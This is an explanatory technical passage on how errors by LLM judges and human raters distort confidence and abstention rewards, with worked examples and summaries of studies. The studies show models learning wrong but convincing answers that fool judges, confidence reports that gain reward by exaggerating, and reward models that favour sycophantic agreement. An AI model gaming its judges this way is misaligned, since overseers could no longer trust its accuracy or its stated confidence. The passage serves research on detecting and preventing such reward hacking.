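A judge's errors can distort a model's confidence without changing which answer it gives. If the judge's error rates are the same for all answers and add up to less than 1, the answer most likely to be true is also the one the judge is most likely to accept. A and B change places because the judge's error rates differ between them. The numbers fit a judge who rejects 45% of true explanations like A and accepts 5% of false ones, but accepts every true explanation like B and 87.5% of false ones.

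A judge's errors weaken the incentive to find the true answer even when its error rates are constant. The typical judge of code feedback accepts answers held with credence 0.9 only 17 percentage points more often than answers held with credence 0.1. If a more polished style raised acceptance by 20 points, a polished answer that is probably false would score higher on average than a plain one that is probably true.

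Asking for several answers helps the customer somewhat. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to list several candidates, each with its own confidence. On a set of medical cases, a list of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. With a judge, the refund agent would list both explanations, so the customer would at least see A. But the confidences that score best would be 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B. Puri and colleagues cap the total confidence at 1 when only one answer can be right. With that cap, the best pair would be 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, still in the wrong order.

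### When "I don't know" pays

Suppose an accepted answer scores 1, a rejected one scores 0 and "I don't know" scores t. If the judge accepts an answer with probability r, answering scores r on average, so it beats abstaining only when r is greater than t. With the calibration reward, an answer scores r² instead, so r must exceed the square root of t. A common version gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When an answer key settles the score, an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this sets the threshold for p at one half for every question.

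Suppose t = 0.5 and the judge accepts only 40% of true answers to one kind of question, perhaps because the true answers sound strange. A model that assigns probability 1 to the true answer has an expected score of 0.4 for giving it and 0.5 for saying "I don't know", so it scores higher by abstaining. If answers were scored against the truth, giving the true answer would earn 1.

A lenient judge creates the opposite problem. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p is greater than (t − a)/(1 − a − b), where a and b are the judge's error rates. The table applies this formula to several judges.

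| Judge | a | b | Credence needed to answer, t = 0.5 | Credence needed, t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Errs one time in ten, either way | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Typical judge of code feedback | 0.75 | 0.04 | none, always answer | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same task | 0.465 | 0.162 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Accepts 40% of true answers, no false ones | 0 | 0.60 | never answer | never answer |

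With the judge in the third row and t = 0.5, giving an answer has an expected score of 0.75 even when the model assigns it zero probability of being true. The Gemini judge makes the model answer too often when t is 0.5 and abstain too often when t is 0.8, so whoever sets the scoring rule needs a judge's error rates to predict which of the two it will cause.

Abstention and stated confidence are closely related. Tan and colleagues, building on a proposal by Kalai and others, consider a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p, the model's probability of being right, is above t. They show that a calibration reward is equivalent to a weighted mix of such quizzes over all values of t. Stating a confidence of 0.9 amounts to answering in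 every quiz with a threshold below 0.9 and abstaining in the rest. A judge that shifts the threshold below which abstaining scores better therefore also shifts the stated confidence that scores best.

#### How training finds the threshold

The threshold describes the best response, but a model has to learn it by comparing its own attempts. *TruthRL* (2025) gives the example of a group of two responses, an abstention and a false answer. If both earn −1, neither scores above the group's average, so the update doesn't favor the abstention. In the experiments, such a reward quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero, while a reward of 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer preserved it.

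The three-way reward can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) found that early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always scores above the group average. The model may then abstain on everything, and learning stops because all responses earn the same reward. A strict judge could cause this even when the model knows the answers. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer and rejects 60% of correct answers, a model that always answers correctly will get only rejections on 60% of the questions, and any abstention it tries on them will score higher.

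Developers can adjust the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* varies the reward by question. Abstaining earns 1 if all the model's attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. If a judge decided which attempts succeed, abstaining would earn −1, the lowest reward, on questions where the judge accepted a false answer on every attempt.

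### What the published guarantees cover

The theorem guarantees that the best confidence for a model to report is the probability that the grader used in training will accept its answer. In most published methods, that grader is a program that compares the answer with a stored one.

| Work | What settles "correct" in training |
|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | exact match for HotpotQA, a program that compares mathematical expressions for mathematics |
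| Tan and colleagues | enough words in common for HotpotQA, the same program for mathematics |
| Puri and colleagues | exact match for medical diagnoses |
| *RL-ARC* | match with a reference answer |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | a verifier that compares the answer with a reference answer |

For these methods, the guarantee is close to a guarantee about truth, but the comparison with the stored answer can still be wrong. Tan and colleagues accept a HotpotQA answer if its word-overlap score exceeds 0.7. "The second battle of Bull Run" would therefore pass when the stored answer is "the first battle of Bull Run", since five of the six words match. They warn that such grading noise may affect the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues found that errors by the checking program could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program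 can check almost perfectly.

In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use a logarithmic reward to train the confidence a model states in its diagnosis. The reward formula contains a general function that returns "true" or "false" for an answer. In their version, it returns "true" when the answer matches the patient's recorded diagnosis. A developer could replace that check with a model judge without altering the rest of the formula, and the proof of calibration would then apply to the judge's verdicts.

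Language models already decide the reward for answers to some factual questions. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 10,000 such questions and used a language model to judge whether each answer was equivalent to the stored one, because they considered fixed rules unsuitable. They didn't ask the trained model to report its confidence. If they had, and had added a calibration reward, the guarantee would apply to the probability that the judge declares a match. Because the judge is given the right answer, this should usually be close to the probability that the model's answer is correct.

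A reference-free judge has no such anchor, and Agnihotri and Kapoor note that a single token can fool some model judges. The theorem still holds for such a judge, and a test that uses the same judge would appear to confirm it. If the refund agent gave 100 answers like B at a confidence of 0.9, the judge would accept about 90, so the agent would look perfectly calibrated. But only about 20 of the 100 answers would be true.

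## What happens when the report can change the verdict?

A judge usually reads the answer and its explanation before deciding, and sometimes the stated confidence too. If a confident report makes the judge more willing to accept, the acceptance probability r depends on the report q. The agent can then lower its penalty by making the verdict easier to predict, even if its report becomes less accurate.

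### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose the refund judge accepts the claim with probability r = 0.2 + 0.7q, where q is the report. The chance of acceptance then rises from 20% for a report of 0 to 90% for a report of 1. Only one report is self-consistent, meaning it equals the acceptance probability it produces. Solving q = 0.2 + 0.7q gives q = 0.2/0.3, or about 0.667.

The expected Brier penalty is still (q − r)² + r(1 − r). The table shows both terms for four reports, along with the expected penalty if the reports were scored against the truth and the agent's credence were 0.3.

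| Report | Acceptance probability | (q − r)² | r(1 − r) | Penalty, judge settles | Penalty, truth settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 0.30 (credence) | 0.41 | 0.012 | 0.242 | 0.254 | 0.210 |
| 0.667 (self-consistent) | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.344 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.700 |

The self-consistent report matches the judge's acceptance probability exactly, but the verdict is still uncertain, so the penalty is 0.222. A report of 1 overstates the acceptance probability by 0.1, which adds only 0.01 to the penalty, and it makes the verdict much more predictable. The total penalty falls to 0.10, even though this is the worst report in the table for the customer.

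The size of the effect depends on how steeply the judge responds to confidence. If r = c + sq, where s is the slope, the expected penalty is

(1 − 2s)q² + (s − 2c)q + c.

When s is above one half, the coefficient of q² is negative, so the penalty is lowest at either q = 0 or q = 1. The agent's best report is 1 if the self-consistent report is above one half, and 0 if it is below.

When the slope s is below one half, the best report can fall between 0 and 1, but it is still exaggerated. Its distance from one half is (1 − s)/(1 − 2s) times that of the self-consistent report, capped so that the report stays between 0 and 1. If the self-consistent report is 0.667, the best report is 0.69 for a slope of 0.1, 0.75 for a slope of 0.25 and 1 for a slope of 0.4.

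*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studied the same linear response and added audits that fine the forecaster for misreporting. Larger fines reduced the exaggeration, but no fine removed it completely under any strictly proper rule unless the self-consistent report was one half. Chan also considered the opposite response, in which extreme forecasts push the outcome back toward even odds. A judge who distrusts very confident claims might respond this way, and the highest-scoring reports are then too cautious.

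### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run may lead readers to withdraw their money. The classical theory excludes such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites McCarthy (1956), who explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying the forecaster can influence the event.

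*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule can fail when the report can affect the outcome. For any such rule and any self-consistent probability strictly between 0 and 1, the outcome can respond to forecasts in a way that makes some other report score better. Under the Brier rule, the best report can differ from the probability it produces by as much as half the slope, the rate at which that probability changes with the report. If the slope is 0.4, the gap can reach 0.2.

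They also show that, for yes-or-no events, a specially chosen scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to a self-consistent one. But under such a rule, the penalty for an error of a given size must vary enormously with the event's probability, so a model might learn to predict well when that probability is near two thirds and badly when it is near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

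The outcome also depends on the training procedure. Suppose a trainer collects verdicts on the agent's current reports, adjusts the reports to match those verdicts, and repeats. Starting from 0.30, the reports in the example move to 0.41, 0.49, 0.54 and eventually 0.667. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such procedures lead to self-consistent reports under suitable conditions. In the reinforcement learning described earlier, by contrast, each sampled response gets its own verdict, so a response that claims certainty gets credit for the favorable verdict it helped to produce.

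Boeken and colleagues suggest penalizing only the first part, (q − r)², which the trainer can estimate from two or more independent outcomes under the same forecast. In the refund example, a report of certainty would then have an expected penalty of 0.01, and the self-consistent report would have none. But the agent would still tell the customer 0.667 when its credence is 0.3, because this remedy makes the report an accurate prediction of the judge's verdict.

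### How much an explanation sways a judge

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge answers to 180 questions about images such as medical scans and charts. Each judge saw the same answer with and without an explanation supporting it, and had no reference answer to check it against.

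Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with a plain explanation and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% with plain explanations compared with 23.3% without. The explanations therefore made the judges more lenient, without clearly changing how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

A plain explanation raised the false-acceptance rate a from 0.576 to 0.703 and lowered the false-rejection rate b from 0.233 to 0.126. A judge with these average rates would accept an unexplained answer held with credence 0.7 about 71% of the time, and an explained answer held with credence 0.1 about 72% of the time. A model rewarded for acceptance would therefore gain slightly more from explaining the less probable answer than from switching to the more probable one without an explanation.

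Plain explanations swayed the judges about as much as arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. Generic text that didn't support the specific answer made the judges slightly stricter. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations, although explanations did sway Luna on a second set of questions.

Cai and colleagues used explanations that another model wrote on request. A model trained against the judge can also learn which wrong answers and explanations the judge is most likely to accept.

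### Training a model to convince its judge

Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* using self-play, in which one model both writes the answers and judges them. The study used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without an answer key. Training then taught it to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

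Zhou checked the results on 1,319 test problems against an answer key that was never used in training or shown to the judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, but the share of correct answers was 0.209 before training and 0.202 after. The model's wrong answers had become more convincing to the judge. The ones it accepted were shorter on average than before and weren't stuffed with special phrases. They had a clean structure but wrong arithmetic.

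As a control, Zhou kept the training method and questions the same but rewarded answers that matched the key. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's verdicts, not the training method.

Judges that had no part in the training also accepted the wrong answers. The table shows the results from one of the three runs, including those for a panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it.

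| Judge | a, before training | a, after | 1 − a − b, before | 1 − a − b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Panel of three | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.311 | 0.086 |

The quantity 1 − a − b is how much more often a judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. For the judge used in training, it fell to about 6 percentage points. If the model also had to state its confidence, and these rates applied to all its answers, the best confidence to report would be only 0.06 higher for a certainly right answer than for a certainly wrong one.

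#### How large the gap can get

The gap between the pass rate and accuracy follows from the formula for r, with the model's accuracy A in place of its credence:

gap = (1 − A)a − Ab.

The gap can't exceed 1 − A, because the pass rate can't exceed 1. With an initial accuracy of 0.209, the ceiling was 0.791, and the gap observed after training was 0.735.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and having it reply in a short fixed format, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 0.836 and the gap after training was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 0.893 and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right. The gap of 0.735 is therefore an example of what can happen on tasks that a model mostly fails, and not a prediction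 for tasks it can already do.

Some tasks are hard enough without this restriction. Zhou had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, reason normally and write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then selected the program that the same model judged best for each problem. This widened the gap between the judge's approval and the actual test results from 0.20 with a single program to 0.588. The share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The judge's errors can therefore affect which answers a user sees even if nobody trains a model on its verdicts.

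When Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose substantially in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Why a panel shares the problem

After self-play, adding two judges to the strictest one barely helped. The strictest judge alone accepted 57% of the wrong answers, and the three-judge panel accepted 55%. A panel can catch an answer that fools one judge but not another, and this one would have accepted 47% if its judges had erred independently.

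Training with the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge that wasn't part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou uses a proof to explain why such panels fail. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges' errors are otherwise independent. Training moves the model toward wrong answers that look very plausible to all of them. If every judge is almost sure to accept such an answer, the panel is too, whether it requires a majority or unanimity. The same holds for any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The proof doesn't apply if at least one judge checks answers in a way that doesn't depend on how plausible they look.

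Judges share errors even when nobody has trained a model to exploit them, as they did in the panel from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For that panel of nine, a correlation of 0.391 gives the earlier figure of 2.18 independent judges.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation couldn't raise that above 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were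 worth 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

A panel can still be useful for grading a fixed set of answers. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its members. On the other hand, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a comparison in which the median of three language-model judges never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. (The comparison favored the single judge, which the researchers had picked using the same data.)

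Sampling more answers doesn't remove the problem either. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) estimated that a rule-based checker's errors on eight answers to the same question carried about as much information as 1.70 independent errors.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most successful remedy was to have the judge solve the problem before using the candidate answer, which can stay visible throughout. The judge writes "My answer:" followed by its own result, and the candidate answer passes only if it matches that result.

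On a sample of 128 problems, making the judge commit to its own answer first reduced the false-acceptance rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. The baseline judge was told to work out the answer itself and reject when unsure, but it could still give any score. The judge that had to commit first got the right answer 97% of the time. Hiding the candidate entirely worked about as well on the full test set, where the judge accepted 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

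Zhou then repeated the self-play with the hidden-candidate version as the reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed essentially flat in this short training.

The method works because the judge effectively writes its own answer key, so the candidate's style and explanation can no longer influence the verdict. In the refund example, it would reduce the slope of the judge's response to stated confidence from 0.7 to zero.

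The accuracy of that key depends on the judge. If the judge answers independently, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge, which caps its false-acceptance rate at 7%. The same model was right only about 20% of the time in the restricted format being graded, so the judge was far more capable than the model it graded. The test therefore can't show how well the method works when the two are equally capable.

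The coding experiment included weaker judges. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own programs were mostly wrong, committing first increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

Cai and colleagues tested a looser version by instructing ten judges to answer the question before grading. This increased rejection of wrong answers by 13% on average compared with explanations alone, though the effect varied between judges. The 14 judges in the full study answered only 52% of the questions correctly on average, so their own answers would often have been a poor answer key.

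The method also needs answers that a program can compare. This is easy when the judge commits to a number, but harder with replies to a customer's complaint, because two good replies may have few words in common. If the judge and the model tend to make the same mistake, the model is still rewarded for it.

### Whether a better judge is enough

In Zhou's main experiment, the model judged itself. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate judges, kept them fixed during training, and let the models write out their reasoning. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairs. Each judge answered yes or no to whether a solution's final answer was correct, and the reward rose with the probability the judge gave to "yes".

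The judges accepted more answers to held-out problems in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded acceptance. Average accuracy on those problems did not rise by more than 0.04 in any pair at any check during training, and Wang couldn't distinguish gains that small from chance. Accuracy fell under the weaker judges.

A typical accepted error came from a problem in which three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

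During training, accuracy did rise on the randomly sampled answers the models learned from. But in the four pairs that Wang checked, most of this rise came from the samples becoming more like the answer that was already the model's most likely one. Someone who watched only the training samples might have concluded that the models were learning mathematics.

Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct answers. The larger model's held-out accuracy rose by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller model's rose by 0.022, which was not distinguishable from zero. The lack of progress can therefore be attributed to the judges only in the larger model, since the smaller one might not have improved even with a perfect judge.

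The table shows the seven judges paired with the smaller model, whose accuracy started at 0.33. The second column gives the probability, before training, that the judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. False acceptances are measured at a threshold where each judge initially accepted 80% of right answers.

| Judge | Right answer scored above wrong one | False acceptance, before | False acceptance, steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
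|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Better judges were exploited less deeply. Wang measured depth by how far the false-acceptance rate had moved from its starting value toward 1. Over the 12 pairs, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with judge quality. Within each family, the larger judge was exploited less deeply. Size didn't explain the differences between families, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge did much better than the OLMo judge of the same size. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

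A rival explanation is that exploitation depends on the gap in capability between the judge and the model it grades. Wang attributes to Kenton and colleagues the view that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang tested this explanation by comparing the 0.5-billion-parameter model under the 3-billion Qwen judge with the 1.5-billion model under the 7-billion judge. The first judge had the larger lead over its model, so if the rival explanation were right, it should have resisted exploitation at least as long as the second. Instead, its false-acceptance rate moved halfway toward 1 after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the second.

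This comparison favors judge quality but doesn't settle the question. With only 12 pairs, Wang couldn't statistically separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of its lead. In all but one pair, the judge was at least as large as the model it graded. The exception was a 0.6-billion-parameter judge paired with the 1.5-billion model, but it was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems to the model's 61%. It also came from a different model family, which could have affected the result. No pair had a model that was clearly more capable than its judge.

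## How do human raters' errors get into the score?

The judges in Wang's experiments were language models instructed to grade, but a reward model also picks up errors from human raters. Developers show raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the reward model to many thousands of these choices. If hurried raters tend to pick the answer that sounds more confident, the reward model gives such answers higher scores. Training then rewards the language model for sounding confident on every question, including those no rater saw.

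### How choices become a reward

A reward model assigns each answer a number, R. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write out the loss that developers usually minimize when they fit it:

loss = −average of ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)).

Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) converts a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it assumes that a rater's chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards.

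This loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign flipped, applied to the rater's choice, so the reward model does best by predicting what raters will choose. If a share f of raters choose the first answer, the loss is lowest when the difference in reward, d, is ln(f/(1 − f)), which makes σ(d) equal to f.

Suppose raters compare two replies to a customer about a refund, a true one that hedges and a false one that sounds confident. In one office, every rater means to choose the true reply but clicks the wrong one 30% of the time. In another, 30% of raters check the facts and choose the true reply, while the other 70% hurry and choose the confident one.

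| Comparisons of the two replies | Random slips: chance that most choices favor the false reply | Consistent bias: chance that most choices favor the false reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| Unlimited: reward of the true reply minus reward of the false one | +0.85 | −0.85 |

More data corrects the first office's ranking but makes the second office's wrong ranking more certain. Slips shrink the difference in reward from 2.20 at a slip rate of 10% to 0.85 at 30%, but the order stays right as long as raters slip less than half of the time. In the earlier refund example, random errors distorted the agent's best probability because a probability has to be the right size, whereas a ranking only has to be in the right order.

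Developers rarely collect a hundred comparisons of one pair, so the reward model has to rely on features that many pairs share. Suppose that raters choose a true reply over an equally confident false one 70% of the time, and a confident reply over an equally true hedged one 80% of the time. A reward model that adds these two effects as log-odds gives 0.85 for truth and 1.39 for confidence. It then scores a confident false reply 0.54 higher than a hedged true one on any subject.

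### How training enlarges a small preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies what happens when developers train a language model on such a reward. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The usual training objective maximizes the reward, R, but penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. The exact solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βR), where a larger β puts more weight on the reward relative to the penalty.

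If a model originally gives the assured false reply 20% of the time and the hedged true one 80% of the time, training with the difference of 0.54 raises the false reply's share to 30% when β = 1, 79% when β = 5 and 98% when β = 10. The reward model predicts that only 63% of raters would choose the false reply over the true one, yet at β = 10 the trained model gives it almost every time. If the original model never gave the false reply, its share would stay at zero.

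Shapira and colleagues work out which preferences among raters cause this. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. A few strong preferences for correction can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. If raters favor agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs and correction by 98 to 2 in a tenth, agreement wins 54% of the choices but gets slightly less reward on average. The result already assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not fix the problem.

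They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

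### Confidence over hedging

An early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), varied how assertive outputs were and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also affected how annotators marked errors, so asking raters to look for mistakes doesn't remove its influence.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the human choices behind an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). Raters seemed to prefer plain statements to both hedges and declarations of certainty. In a separate experiment, people relied on an AI's plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when it said "I'm certain",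 so a preference for plain statements is close to a preference for apparent certainty.

The reward model's scores imply a much stronger preference for plain wording over hedged wording than the raters' choices suggest. The model gave plain openings to an answer an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings predicts that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, raters preferred hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the texts in the datasets differed in many other ways, while the test phrases differed only in their wording.

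Leng and colleagues added random confidence scores to two otherwise identical copies of an answer, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no such confidence scores, so the reward models had applied a preference for confidence to a format that raters had hardly ever judged.

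Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader of a standard ranking at the time. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". When X was wrong, all five models tended to score the direct version higher. When X was right, hedging it lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer by 22.6% on average. The researchers also checked whether each model favored a low, medium or high confidence label on an answer. The correlation between the favored label and whether the model could identify the correct answer ranged from 0.00 to 0.35.

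#### Evidence that points the other way

Raters penalize some kinds of caution but not others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people in 35 countries had rated from 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for which model had written them. Caution and caveat phrases changed the rating by 0.05 points per standard deviation, which is indistinguishable from zero. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered it by 2.14 points, and length raised it by 5.56. People also perceived longer responses as more factual.

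This weakens the claim that people dislike hedging in general. But telling someone to see a doctor is different from admitting that an answer may be wrong, and well over half of these conversations were about the participants' values or a controversial topic. So the result is little evidence of how raters treat "I'm not sure" in reply to a factual question.

Raters can also lower a model's score for hedging without being biased. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI partner's contributions. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the contributions that were wrong, acceptance of these fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right ones didn't change significantly. People used these hedges well, but a model that gets a point for each acceptance would lose 25 points per hundred wrong contributions by hedging them. A second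 set of hedges, placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, sometimes fell on right contributions, and acceptance of those dropped from 87% to 49%, although no difference in that condition was statistically significant.

Even a careful rater who takes hedges seriously imposes this penalty, though a hurried rater who prefers confident writing makes it larger. The penalty disappears only if the score gives credit for stating the right confidence or for abstaining, as the calibration rewards do.

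### Agreement over correction

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) fitted a statistical model to data Anthropic had collected on people's choices between helpful answers. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also favored truthful answers, so a correction can still win if its truthfulness counts for more than its disagreement with the user.

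*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets for how far they validated the user, and took into account whether the user's claim was sound. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so much of the apparent bias toward agreement may come from raters correctly rewarding answers that agree with a user who is right.

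A reward model can still apply that preference when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues took questions on which each reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The table shows how often the scores followed the suggestion.

| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
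| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The first column should be zero, since the models could identify the right answer without help. The researchers tried to remove the preference by deleting a single direction from each model's internal representation. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without losing agreement with right ones or causing other damage, which suggests the two weren't cleanly separated inside the reward models.

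These tests don't show that the errors came from raters, because a reward model may also inherit preferences from the language model it started as. An experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) isolated the fitting step by adding a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset, so that the phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred answer. A standard reward model fitted to the altered data was vulnerable to flattering wrong answers. On ordinary examples, it was generally less accurate than the two alternatives tested, especially when the researchers had altered more of the data.

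#### Where raters get the preference

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might reward agreement with a mistake because the agreeing answer seems kinder or because the rater shares the mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on the site Chatbot Arena, where users submit their own prompts and pick the better of two replies. They haven't tested this conjecture.

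Working conditions may add to the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when raters must choose while unsure, their choice may not reflect any preference. When answers have both strengths and weaknesses, raters tend to judge by whichever feature stands out. The proposed remedies include an "unsure" option, realistic time limits and pay that doesn't penalize careful thought.

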